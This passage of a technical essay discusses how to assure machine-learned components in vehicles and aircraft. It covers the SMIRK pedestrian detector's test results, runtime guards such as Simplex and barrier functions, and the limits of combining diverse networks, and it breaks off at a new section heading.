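| Measure | Limit | Pedestrian detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
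| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | at most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The largest error in a pedestrian's position was 12.8 centimetres, well within the limit of 50.

The pedestrian detector alone exceeded the limit on false detections. Adding the anomaly detector fixed this and rejected all the simple shapes, but it also rejected real detections of pedestrians, and the number of images with a missed pedestrian within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-image sequences, but the test report used a limit of 3%, and the verifiers concluded that the component met all its requirements. Under the written requirements, the component fails with or without the anomaly detector.

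In the published results, adding the anomaly detector caused 2,762 more misses over all distances, and 2,546 of them (92%) were of the construction worker, one of the three figures that the team had reserved for the final tests. The training data had contained nobody dressed like him, which probably explains why the detector treated him as an anomaly. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it, so one such mistake could stop the car from braking for him at all. In the four planned system tests that used this figure, however, the car did brake for him.

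Those system tests put the complete car in the simulator. The team chose 25 scenes with pedestrians from 2,430 possible combinations, so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. SMIRK began braking at the first opportunity in all 25 and never braked for a simple shape, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two scenes. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres ahead and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second. The collision was about a second away, and the brakes barely reduced the speed. Both scenes counted as passes because the test required only that SMIRK start to brake.

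Borg and colleagues admit several limits. The simulated world has almost no variety and contains only what somebody scripts, so the tests provide little evidence about false alarms on a real road. Every simulated pedestrian also has the same radar signature. SMIRK misses about 22% of pedestrians who are partly outside the camera's view, and the team turned the anomaly detector off within 10 metres because its results there were unreliable.

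Another limit is that the team largely removed the record of who had contributed what, because the industrial partners were so wary of liability. An assessor therefore cannot check whether the right people did the work, which weakens any argument that relies on its quality.

### Good process and the rate of failure

If the team corrected all these defects, an assessor would still not know how often the car would fail to brake for a real pedestrian. SMIRK braked in all 50 tests that called for it, which were 25 planned scenes and 25 copies with small random changes. Even if these had been random samples of real encounters, 50 successes would show, with 95% confidence, only that the car misses fewer than about 6% of them. At SIL 3, a function needed less than once a year may fail at most once in 1,000 demands, and demonstrating that would take about 3,000 successes in a row. Careful labelling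 and thorough inspections make a low failure rate more likely, but nobody knows by how much.

Defenders of learning assurance can reply that conventional software also lacks a measured failure rate. ASILs are not defined by failure rates, and the FAA relies on planned, systematic work for complex systems because nobody can test them exhaustively. Hawkins and colleagues likewise hold that assurance of the development process matters for a network "as for more traditional software". If regulators accept a flight-control program without a measured failure rate, it seems inconsistent to reject a network for lacking one.

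The reply holds for everything that people can still read, such as requirements, labels, training scripts and test plans. Reviewers can inspect these as they would in any other product, and they do find mistakes. SMIRK's inspection found two missing requirements, and anyone who compares the published documents can find the limit that changed from 1% to 3%.

Conventional process works much less well for the network itself. It gives confidence largely by exposing the product to review. A reviewer who reads the code for SMIRK's four-second rule can tell what it will do at speeds that nobody tested, and a programmer who finds a fault there can change that line and trace what else the change affects. Hawkins and colleagues concede that it is hard to see how to change a network that has failed a test. Developers usually add data and retrain, which can alter every weight, so they must run the tests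 again. EASA asks for confidence that people have "identified and corrected" the errors. Conventional process can provide this for errors in the data and the training process, but in the network itself only for errors that some test happened to trigger.

The conventional process also has a long record, and regulators trust it partly because airliners built under it crash so rarely. Learning assurance has no such record, and Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals only by the end of 2025. Older standards also began without a record, but their record since then comes from software that people could read.

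An advantage of a network is that testers can run it on hundreds of thousands of labelled images and measure its errors directly. EASA also tends to prefer evidence about the frozen network to reliance on the tools that trained it. Such testing can support a claim of an error rate of a few per cent, or a fraction of one per cent with enough independent data, for conditions like those of the test. But even an error rate of 1% is ten times the limit that SIL 3 sets for a function needed less than once a year, and SIL 4 is stricter.

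SMIRK's safety case makes a less demanding claim because it still relies on the driver. When the anomaly detector rejects an object, the car leaves the braking to the driver, who may have seen the construction worker that the software rejected.

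## The case for guarding the learned component with simpler software

SMIRK relies on its driver, but Bloomfield and Rushby would rely on a guard, a component that checks another component's output or behaviour while the system runs and can override that component. If engineers can assure the guard by conventional methods, the safety argument can rest on it and require little trust in the network.

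Engineers can certify a conventional flight-control computer because they understand almost completely how its critical parts work, what the hazards are and how the design deals with each one. Nobody understands a large neural network that well, so Bloomfield and Rushby want safety to depend on it as little as possible.

Bloomfield and Rushby call this the dependability perspective. In the opposite view, the trustworthiness perspective, careful training and testing of the network count as evidence in the safety argument. They see the two as ends of a spectrum and expect many systems to need both, because a guard that has to recognise other road users may itself need machine learning.

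Nuclear power stations usually have a conventional version of this arrangement. A control system runs the plant efficiently, and a limitation system intervenes when the plant drifts towards the edge of its safe range. A separate shutdown system stops the reactor if that is not enough. The safety guarantee depends on the shutdown system, but the limitation system is still useful because emergency shutdowns are disruptive and expensive.

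A guard can greatly reduce the estimated probability of system failure if engineers have good reason to think it may contain no faults. Let *p* be the probability that the learned controller fails on a randomly chosen demand, and *q* the probability that the guard has any fault that could make it fail. The probability that both fail on that demand is then at most *p* × *q*. Engineers can multiply these probabilities because whether the guard has such a fault does not depend on which situation comes up. They normally cannot multiply the failure rates of two channels, since a situation that is hard for one is often hard for the other.

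With *p* and *q* both at 1%, the limit is 1 failure in 10,000 demands, ten times better than SIL 3 requires. But *q* has to cover mistakes in the guard's requirements as well as in its code. For example, a guard against forward collisions doesn't protect against a collision from the side, even if its code is perfect.

### The Simplex architecture

Most guards that switch between controllers follow the Simplex architecture, which engineers devised in the 1990s to try new controllers on running equipment without endangering it. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes its parts. A high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, normally operates the system. A fallback controller is simpler and usually performs less well, but is certified to keep the system safe. Certified logic switches control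 between the two.

The system must switch to its fallback controller before an accident becomes unavoidable. If a car is 3 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 10 metres per second, no controller can prevent a crash. Engineers therefore work out the recoverable set, the states from which the fallback controller can still keep the system safe. For a car approaching an obstacle, a state consists of its speed and its distance from the obstacle.

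At regular intervals, the system goes through the same steps:

1. The switching logic reads the current state from the sensors.
2. It calculates every state that the system could reach before the next decision, whatever the learned controller does.
3. If all the states along the way are safe, and all those at the end of the interval are recoverable, the learned controller stays in charge.
4. Otherwise the fallback controller takes over and brings the system back to safety.
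5. Once the system is well inside the recoverable set, the switching logic may return control to the learned controller.

If the system starts in a recoverable state, it stays safe because each decision either keeps it in a recoverable state or hands control to the fallback while recovery is still possible. The argument depends on a reliable model of the vehicle, correct sensor readings and a working fallback. The only assumption about the learned controller is that its commands cannot exceed the machine's physical limits.

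This explains why the design is still popular in work on neural networks. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) builds its runtime protection on Simplex, to limit what a learned controller may do where full verification is not feasible. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes extending the design to groups of vehicles, each running its own guard. This is much harder, because two manoeuvres that are safe separately may be dangerous together.

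### A switching rule for an approaching obstacle

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed *v*. The switching logic decides every *T* seconds, the car can accelerate at no more than *a*, and the fallback controller can count on braking at *b*. In the worst case, the learned controller accelerates as hard as it can until the next decision. The car then covers *vT* + ½*aT*² and reaches a speed of *v* + *aT*. A car that brakes at *b* from that speed needs a further (*v* + *aT*)²/2*b* to stop. The fallback controller must therefore take over as soon as the distance *d* to the obstacle satisfies

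*d* ≤ *vT* + ½*aT*² + (*v* + *aT*)²/2*b*

If a car is travelling at 10 m/s, makes a decision every 0.2 seconds and can accelerate at up to 2 m/s², it could travel up to 2.04 metres and reach 10.4 m/s before its next decision.

| Braking the fallback can count on | Distance before the next decision | Braking distance | Takeover due at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 2.04 m | 9.01 m | 11.1 m |
| 4 m/s² | 2.04 m | 13.52 m | 15.6 m |

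An engineer who wants to allow for wet roads will choose the lower braking figure, but this causes unnecessary emergency stops on dry roads. A learned controller that begins to brake at 5 m/s² from 13 metres away would stop the car with 3 metres to spare. Under the cautious rule, the fallback controller has already taken over at 15.6 metres and begun an emergency stop.

Overestimating the available braking is more dangerous than underestimating it. If the rule assumes braking of 6 m/s² and the road allows only 4 m/s², the car can still be moving at 6 m/s when it reaches the obstacle. The takeover distance also rises steeply with speed. At 20 m/s, with braking of 6 m/s², takeover is due 38.7 metres from the obstacle, three and a half times as far away as at the lower speed.

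Phan and colleagues use the same reasoning to stop a small rover from running out of power. The rover has no map, so its fallback is to retrace its path to the last charging station. The switching logic reserves enough energy to go forward for one more decision period, turn around, and retrace the whole path to the station. In a simulation with a full charge of 100 units, the rover turned back at 29.07 units and reached the station with 0.07 left.

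The switching rule wasted almost no energy, but the simulation assumed that motors and position estimates had no errors. The formula has a term for such errors, which the simulation set to zero. If the return journey had taken 1% more energy than predicted, the rover would have stopped just short of the station. The proof that the rover never hits an obstacle also relies on simplifying assumptions: obstacles do not move, and the rover can stop instantly.

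Phan and colleagues also show that guards on separate components may have to switch together. The mission planner can send the rover back to the charger, but only the certified navigation software is guaranteed to get it there within the energy budget. If the planner switched to its fallback while the ordinary navigation software kept steering, the energy reserve would no longer be enough.

### Guards that correct a command

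A switching guard replaces the learned controller entirely, even if a small change to its command would have been enough. Engineers who want gentler interventions can use a control barrier function. They define a quantity *h* that is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. Then they require every command to satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ*h*

where γ is a positive constant. When *h* is large, the system may approach the boundary quickly. As *h* shrinks, the permitted speed of approach shrinks with it, and at the boundary *h* may not decrease at all.

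At each moment, the guard solves a small optimisation problem to find the command closest to the learned controller's output among those that satisfy the safety condition. A safe command passes through unchanged.

For the car, a natural choice is *h* = *d* − *v*²/2*b*, the distance that would remain if it braked fully now. Differentiating *h* gives an acceleration limit of *b*(γ*h*/*v* − 1). The table applies this limit at 10 m/s, with *b* = 6 m/s² and γ = 1 per second, to a learned controller that constantly commands an acceleration of 2 m/s².

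| Distance to obstacle | Highest acceleration allowed | Command after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 4.0 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² (unchanged) |
| 20 m | 1.0 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² |
| 15 m | −2.0 m/s² | gentle braking at 2.0 m/s² |
| 8.3 m | −6.0 m/s² | full braking |

The car begins to slow well before 11.1 metres, where the switching guard would have braked hard. A larger γ makes the correction later and sharper. The guarantee assumes continuous correction, so a computer that acts every 0.2 seconds needs an extra margin. Sometimes no command satisfies every condition, for instance when the guard must avoid both the car in front and another close behind. Phan and colleagues consider this kind of correction less flexible than Simplex, where a fallback controller can pursue a different goal, as the rover's does when it turns back.

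Shields do a similar job for programs that learn by trial and error. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes them as enforcing safety rules, written in temporal logic, by monitoring or correcting unsafe actions. Designers first build a simplified model of the world with a finite number of states and actions. They then work backwards from the forbidden states to find every state from which the system can always avoid them, whatever its surroundings do. While the system runs, the shield blocks any action that could lead out of this safe set.

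A shield blocks a warehouse robot from entering an empty, narrow aisle if a forklift could enter from the far end and the robot could not reverse out in time. The shield can also work during training, so that the robot learns without crashing. The main obstacle is the number of possible states, since ten quantities with ten possible values each give ten billion.

In 2017, Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, proposed a set of rules specifically for traffic, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Its rule for following another car uses the same worst case as the switching rule, with a response time in place of the decision period. It then subtracts the distance the car in front needs to stop, *v*²/2*b*, where *v* is that car's speed and *b* its hardest possible braking. If both cars are travelling at 10 m/s, the rear car can count on braking at 4 m/s², and the front car brakes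 at no more than 8 m/s², the minimum gap is 15.6 − 6.3 = 9.3 metres. The rear car has to brake if the gap is smaller.

Other rules in the scheme cover cutting in, right of way and places where a parked van might hide a child. The rules aim to ensure that the car never causes a collision, though it may still be in one that others cause. They can ensure this only if other drivers stay within the assumed limits. Someone has to choose those limits, and cautious ones make the car leave long gaps that other drivers will fill.

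Switching rules, barrier functions, shields and traffic rules all rely on a world model, so none of them protects a pedestrian who is missing from that model.

### Eight ways to arrange the guards

Bloomfield and Rushby describe eight designs, classified by where the guard gets its information about the world. Their action guard is conventional software that checks planned actions against a world model built by learned perception. Their backup guard is also conventional software, but it has its own sensing, which does not use machine learning.

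| | Arrangement | Assured? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learned perception and action, no guard | No | Safety depends entirely on the learned parts. |
| 2 | Backup guard only | Yes | The guard works without the learned parts, though in a car its coverage and crude responses need justification. |
| 3 | Action guard only | No | An error in the world model misleads the guard too. |
| 4 | Action guard and backup guard | Yes | The backup guard provides the assurance, and the action guard means it has to intervene less often. |
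| 5 | Action guard with a separate learned world model | No | Either model could be the wrong one, and nothing compares them. |
| 6 | Action guard, with diverse perception systems that build one shared world model | Weakly | Diversity gives some reason to trust the shared model. |
| 7 | Action guard, diverse perception with a shared world model, and backup guard | Yes | The backup guard provides the assurance, and better perception reduces the demands on it. |
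| 8 | Action guard, diverse perception with a shared world model, and several specialised backup guards | Yes | An assured detector selects the backup guard that suits the current conditions. |

All four assured designs have a conventional backup guard. Such a guard works best where the safe region is easy to measure. If an unmanned aircraft must stay inside a fixed block of airspace, an ordinary navigation system can act as the guard, and ordinary guidance software can turn the aircraft back at the edge. Designers can sometimes change the task to make this kind of guard possible. A driverless shuttle on its own track, for example, does not need to recognise the traffic that a shuttle on a public road would meet.

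Bloomfield and Rushby worry that a backup guard would brake too often and too hard on public roads. In their example, the main system recognises a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, but the backup guard detects only an obstruction and slams on the brakes. A middle layer that also treats the box as an unknown obstruction could change lanes earlier, so the backup guard would not need to brake. This layer needs only modest assurance, because an error in it leads to an unpleasant stop and the backup guard still prevents a crash.

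Specialised backup guards address the same complaint. In dense traffic, forward radar and emergency braking may be enough. On a motorway, a guard could use cameras that look further ahead, and image processing without machine learning, to reduce speed early. Bloomfield and Rushby think detecting which of these conditions applies is simple enough to assure. They propose this approach but report no trial of it.

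Researchers disagree about how much a guard can detect without machine learning. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the safety monitor use the network's outputs, which is usually forbidden in such designs.

### What a certified guard still asks of the network

In aviation, a guard reduces the assurance a network needs but does not remove the need for it. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) examines the consequences, starting with two older designs that each solve half the problem.

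A monitor alone can disconnect a component that produces wrong outputs, which is acceptable only if the aircraft can do without the function. A backup preserves the function, but without a monitor the main component has to detect its own failure and disengage, and there is little evidence that learned components can do this. Runtime assurance combines a monitor and a backup with a switch.

Suppose the whole function requires DAL A. Current practice then requires the monitor, switch and backup to meet DAL A, and Fenn and colleagues list three further conditions:

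- The learned component must itself meet at least DAL C.
- The monitor must correctly detect every failure condition of the component, under all operating conditions.
- No failure of the component may cause the monitor to fail.

They think isolating the two parts from each other may satisfy the last condition, but they are unsure whether anyone can meet the other two for a learned component. The DAL C condition also conflicts with the purest form of Bloomfield and Rushby's position, in which the network needs no assurance of its own. EASA's present limit allows learned components at DAL C, so an applicant in Europe could in principle combine a guard with learning assurance at that level.

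The requirement to detect every failure is harder to meet. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) divide a safety monitor into guards for the environment, for the component's health and for its behaviour. An environment guard might use a separate light sensor to detect that it is too dark for a network trained in daylight. Fenn and colleagues point out that this works only for conditions engineers already know are a problem. Monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs in general are often learned components themselves.

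Engineers also have to choose the boundary of the guarded component carefully, because most networks receive data that ordinary software has already cleaned up. If the monitor receives the same data, a reading corrupted by that software may cause errors in both the network and the monitor. Engineers therefore have to assure the clean-up software to the monitor's level or give the monitor its own inputs.

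ASTM F3269, an aviation standard, explains how to use runtime assurance for functions too complex to certify by the usual methods. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the 2017 edition, written for unmanned aircraft, as an endorsement of conventional guards. In the slides for their paper, Fenn and colleagues cite the 2021 edition as a sign that engineers increasingly recommend this design for complex functions they do not trust.

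### A guard with a service record

The same slides give the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) as an existing example of runtime assurance. It protects fighter pilots who have lost consciousness, become disoriented or fixed their attention on a target. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up. If that path comes too close to the ground and the pilot has not acted, the system flies the manoeuvre. In Simplex terms, the pilot replaces the learned controller and the recovery manoeuvre is the fallback.

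Controlled flight into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024). The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* puts the total at 12 saves and 13 pilots. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 pilot deaths from such crashes, which would be nearly three-quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths.

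These figures come from two of the system's developers, and counting a "save" means judging what the pilot would otherwise have done. They are still the best evidence that an automatic guard in operational use can take control from a capable but fallible controller and prevent deaths.

Needless interventions were a particular concern, since a fighter pilot may have good reason to fly close to a mountain. One of the design rules listed by Air Combat Command is that the system should activate only when it has to prevent a collision with the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that one series of test flights before the system entered service included about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 hours.

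The evidence applies only partly to cars. Auto GCAS locates the ground using satellite positioning and digital terrain maps, so it doesn't need a neural network, and the terrain stays where it was mapped. A guard for a car has to detect pedestrians, who are not on any map and may step off the kerb at any moment.

Taxiing aircraft are an intermediate case, because a map shows the runway but not a vehicle crossing it. Boeing's experimental network TaxiNet estimates from camera images how far an aircraft is from the centreline. Collins Aerospace has demonstrated runtime assurance for a network for this kind of task, using several different monitors and an architecture based on the 2017 edition of ASTM F3269. The guarded system remained safe when the network had defects. The system's designers ran the demonstration themselves, so it is much weaker evidence than the service record of Auto GCAS.

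### Experiments with learned controllers

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) put neural networks in control of two real machines, with a guard for each. Each network ran on the same chip as its guard but in a separate virtual machine, a software partition that keeps faults and attacks on one side from spreading to the other.

One machine was an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it. The network had 769 parameters, and the fallback was a textbook controller. The team calculated a conservative estimate of the recoverable set and turned it into an index that is 0 when the pole is balanced and 1 at the edge of the set. The fallback took over at 1 and returned control to the network at 0.1. The wide gap between these thresholds prevents rapid switching. When a strong push sent the pole towards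 the edge of the set, the fallback steadied it and the network resumed control.

Calculating the index took less than half a microsecond. A complete exchange with the network took up to 3.98 milliseconds, just within the 4 milliseconds available. The monitor also checked that the network was still sending new commands, so it could treat a late command as a fault.

Nesti and colleagues left out one step of the Simplex argument. Their switching logic checked only the pendulum's current state and did not predict whether the next command could push it beyond recovery. They acknowledge that a guarantee requires this prediction. They relied instead on their cautious estimate of the recoverable set, and report that the problem never arose in extensive experiments. To test the estimate, they simulated many states along its edge, varying the pendulum's physical properties by 5%. The fallback recovered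 from all of them, though they note that sampling cannot prove it always will.

The other machine was a wheeled rover that drove along a laboratory corridor. Its guard used only lidar. It divided the space near the rover into zones with speed limits of 1.5 and 1 metre per second, and an inner zone that triggered a stop. After a stop, a person had to approve the restart. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the guard ordered a stop within its 100-millisecond cycle.

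The team also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The rover began to weave, and the guard slowed it whenever it came too near a wall. The rover reached the end of the corridor without stopping or colliding.

However, the attack exposed a gap in the design. To avoid constant false stops in a corridor only about two metres wide, the team had made the side zones smaller than the stopping distance at full speed would suggest. They justified this on the grounds that the network could never command more than 1 metre per second. The attack raised that limit to 2, so the justification no longer held, and the good result depended partly on how the rover happened to drive. A guard should not depend on the component it guards working correctly. The published attack was also a single run, so it shows that the mechanism can work but not how often it fails.

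Manufacturers have begun to use a similar division in cars on sale. In January 2026, Nvidia described the driver-assistance software in the new Mercedes-Benz CLA as two systems that run side by side. An end-to-end network turns sensor data into driving decisions, and a conventional system adds a safety check. A human driver still supervises both. Bloomfield and Rushby would not count such a car as assured if the conventional system relies on a learned world model to perceive the road, because it would then be only an action guard.

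### When the fallback is the hazard

Bloomfield and Rushby warn that both the check and the response to a failed check can introduce new hazards. Sprinklers reduce the danger from fire, but engineers must then consider what happens if the sprinklers fail. For a guard, they must also consider what happens if the fallback works as designed in a situation nobody foresaw.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision and began the usual response of pulling over out of traffic. The taxi dragged the woman, who was still underneath, about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour before it stopped again.

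Cruise lost its licence to operate in the city, and Bloomfield and Rushby think its poor initial response probably contributed. The company recalled 950 cars to change their software so that they would remain stationary after a crash of this kind.

Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in a traffic lane, so designers choose it as a fallback. In this case it was the worst thing the car could do. Pulling over was safe only if nobody was under the car, and the software could not reliably check that. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any training set would have included a pedestrian thrown under the wheels, so more data might not have helped.

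Designers also cannot solve the problem by making every car stop and stay put. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which driverless taxis got in the way of emergency crews. A car should stay still if a person is trapped beneath it but move if it is blocking a fire engine, and a fallback controller that has to distinguish these cases is no longer simple.

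## The case for combining several diverse networks

A car that has to notice a person trapped beneath it needs a detailed world model, and building one usually takes machine learning. Some designers accept this and also that no single network will be good enough. They propose running several channels in parallel, each a complete path from sensor to output, and making them as different as possible. If two channels rarely miss the same pedestrian, together they can be much safer than either alone.

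*A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) argues for combining several diverse networks. If one network misses a person, identical copies will miss the same person, so the paper recommends varying the type of model, the training data or the starting weights, and having a voter pick the majority answer. It takes it as known that models varied in this way make independent errors, and the value of the approach depends largely on whether they do.

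### Voting, separate sensors and fusion

The simplest way to combine several networks is to give them the same image and count their votes. Nagao and Machida (2026) describe three voting rules in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*. The system groups overlapping bounding boxes with the same label, then uses a voting rule to decide which groups to keep. The affirmative rule keeps an object if any network reports it, the consensus rule if at least half do, and the unanimous rule only if all do.

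The choice of rule trades one of SMIRK's hazards, missing pedestrians, against the other, braking when no pedestrian is there. With three independent networks that each miss 1% of pedestrians, the affirmative rule would miss one in a million and the unanimous rule about 3%. But the affirmative rule would also brake whenever any of the three networks falsely detected a pedestrian.

Other designs give each channel its own kind of sensor. Low sun can blind a camera but not a radar, which measures reflections of its own signal. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) describes a self-driving golf cart that measured distance with both a stereo camera and a lidar. Two channels that disagree have no majority, so the designers had to decide which to rely on. They chose the lidar and used the camera to check it, which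 gives up some of the benefit of having two channels.

Fusion merges the channels into one world model before the car plans anything. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer this to giving the planner and its guard separate models, though merging can introduce faults of its own, as it did in the fatal Uber crash of 2018. They favour a world model that predicts each sensor's next reading and corrects itself when the actual reading differs. If a car ahead vanishes from the image, the system can infer that something is hiding it and slow down.

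This design can also miss some errors. If the perception software never detects white trucks against clouds, the world model contains no white trucks and predicts none, so its predictions match the software's output. A second kind of sensor may reveal the error if it detects the truck.

### The arithmetic of independent channels

If two channels each fail once in 10,000 demands and their failures are independent, both fail on the same demand once in 100 million.

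The reduction in testing is just as large. About 30,000 successes in a row would show, with 95% confidence, that a channel fails no more than once in 10,000 demands. Showing directly that a system fails no more than once in 100 million demands would take about 300 million successes, which is infeasible. If it were valid to multiply the failure probabilities of two channels, two test campaigns of about 30,000 demands each could replace that one.

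Even a small share of common-cause failures, in which several channels fail for one shared reason, invalidates this result. If just 1% of each channel's failures come from a shared cause, such as a common power supply, the two channels fail together about once in a million demands. That is a hundred times the rate for independent channels, and reducing the other 99% of failures would hardly lower it. Safety engineers call the share of failures with a common cause the beta factor and estimate it for redundant hardware.

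If redundant hardware components fail together because they share a part, engineers can often find that part and duplicate it. But perception networks may fail together because a pedestrian is hard for any system to detect.

### Why separate development does not give independence

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) analyzes how hard inputs affect redundancy. It considers all the versions of a program that separate teams might write to the same requirements. For each input *x*, θ(*x*) is the share of those versions that fail on it. Eckhardt and Lee called this measure of difficulty the input's intensity.

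Pick two versions at random. On a given input, the chance that both fail is θ(*x*)², because the choice of one version does not affect the choice of the other. Averaging over all the inputs that occur in use gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

If two versions failed independently, the probability that both fail on a random input would be the square of the mean difficulty. The variance of difficulty adds to this probability, and is zero only if every input is equally hard. So even teams that never communicate will produce versions that tend to fail together.

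In every row of the table, each channel fails once in 10,000 demands. The rows differ only in how difficulty is spread across demands, and all failures occur on the hard ones.

| Hard demands | Failure rate of each channel on them | Both channels fail | Improvement from a second channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.01% | 1 in 100 million | 10,000 times |
| 1% | 1% | 1 in 1 million | 100 times |
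| 0.1% | 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 10 times |
| 0.01% | 100% | 1 in 10,000 | none |

In the third row, both channels fail together a thousand times as often as independence predicts. If one channel fails, the demand must have been hard, so the other has a 10% chance of failing too. Tests that measured only each channel's failure rate could not distinguish these four rows.

Adding more channels reduces failures less than it would if the channels failed independently. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average software version fails twice in 10,000 inputs, and no input causes more than 10% of versions to fail. Majority voting among five versions then reduces failures by a factor of about 100, compared with more than 100,000 if failures were independent. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 versions, whereas five would be enough under independence. On inputs that cause more than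 half of all versions to fail, adding versions makes the result worse because the majority is usually wrong.

The formula assumes that both channels come from the same population of designs. For a camera channel *A* and a radar channel *B*, difficulty differs, and the variance gives way to a covariance:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance can be zero or negative if the radar does best where the camera does worst. This is the strongest theoretical argument for mixing sensors, but a small overlap removes much of the gain. Suppose 0.1% of demands are hard for each channel, each channel fails on 10% of its hard demands, and a tenth of each channel's hard demands are hard for both. Both channels then fail together once in a million demands, a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

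### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In the classic 1986 experiment on independence, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities write the same program separately. The program decided from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random acceptance tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared their answers with those of a program that had already been run on several million.

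Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right in 99% of cases. Yet two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

Some pairs were far worse than average. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and one from California failed on all 323 of those cases. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. A system that needed only one of the two to be right would have failed as often as the Virginia program alone.

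The students made mistakes on the same parts of the problem, though they had not copied each other. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student allowed for only one of these. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is false once the computer rounds the numbers.

The experiment covered one problem and fairly short programs. Knight and Leveson did not conclude that multiple versions are useless, and later work supports their caution. Bloomfield and colleagues summarise the evidence, including a programming contest with many thousands of entrants, as showing that a diverse pair gives an average improvement of ten to a hundred times. This is substantial, but far less than the 10,000-fold improvement expected if two channels each failed once in 10,000 demands and their failures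 were independent.

### How far neural networks err together

Different networks might fail together less often than programs written by different students, because they don't depend on programmers who can make the same mistake in geometry. They might also fail together more often, because developers often train different networks on the same images. For example, two pedestrian detectors trained on SMIRK's data would both have learned from images that didn't include a construction worker.

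Nagao and Machida measured how often different networks err on the same objects, using 2,000 images per camera from a driving simulator. They counted missed objects, wrong labels and false detections as errors. One network erred on 19.4% of objects. Two networks of different designs both erred on 9.6%, and five networks of different designs all erred on 4.4%.

They also tested all 21 pairs from a pool of seven networks. They published the share of objects on which both networks erred and the share on which at least one did. From these, one can calculate the largest overlap possible if the networks' errors were independent.

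| Pair of networks | Both err | Independence predicts at most | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS and SSD | 7.1% | 3.9% | 1.8 |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 9.6% | 3.4% | 2.8 |
| SSD and YOLOv5n | 15.8% | 5.2% | 3.0 |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 14.5% | 3.6% | 4.1 |

In all 21 pairs, the networks erred together at least 1.8 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Nagao and Machida found that related designs, such as those in the YOLO family, tended to share more errors than unrelated ones, but the pair with the most shared errors, SSD and YOLOv5n, combines two different families. Developers therefore have to measure the overlap in errors rather than infer it from the names of the designs.

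The ratios look modest only because the networks were inaccurate. When each network is wrong about a fifth of the time, the ratio cannot go much above five, the value it would reach if the networks shared every error. For two channels that each fail once in 10,000 demands, the ratio could reach 10,000. These results show that the errors are dependent, but not how large the ratio would be for more reliable channels.

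A voter does not recover everything that at least one network got right. On a standard accuracy score that runs from 0 to 1, majority voting among the five designs scored 0.559, while the best single design scored 0.588. Voting among four scored slightly higher, at 0.609. When the researchers instead gave one network images from several cameras, every voting rule scored lower than the centre camera alone. The cameras were only 30 centimetres apart, and the researchers scored all of them on the objects visible from the centre, which put the outer ones at a disadvantage.

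These tests varied the networks and the camera positions, but not the type of sensor. Two physically different sensors can still share a blind spot, as happened with the golf cart. Its lidar was there partly to cover the camera's blind spot, but in laboratory tests it sometimes failed to detect an obstacle there. The fault never appeared in the simulator, which shows that simulation can miss such problems. The laboratory was cramped, however, and this case doesn't show how often such faults occur.

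Retraining a network may also change which errors it shares with the others, without anyone noticing. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a network that detects attacks on computer networks, and its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%. But of 170,603 test items, the retrained network got 784 wrong that it had previously got right. If a car's camera network began to make errors like these in cases that its lidar also gets wrong, the update would make the car less safe even though the camera network had become more accurate overall.

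### The credit that car makers can claim

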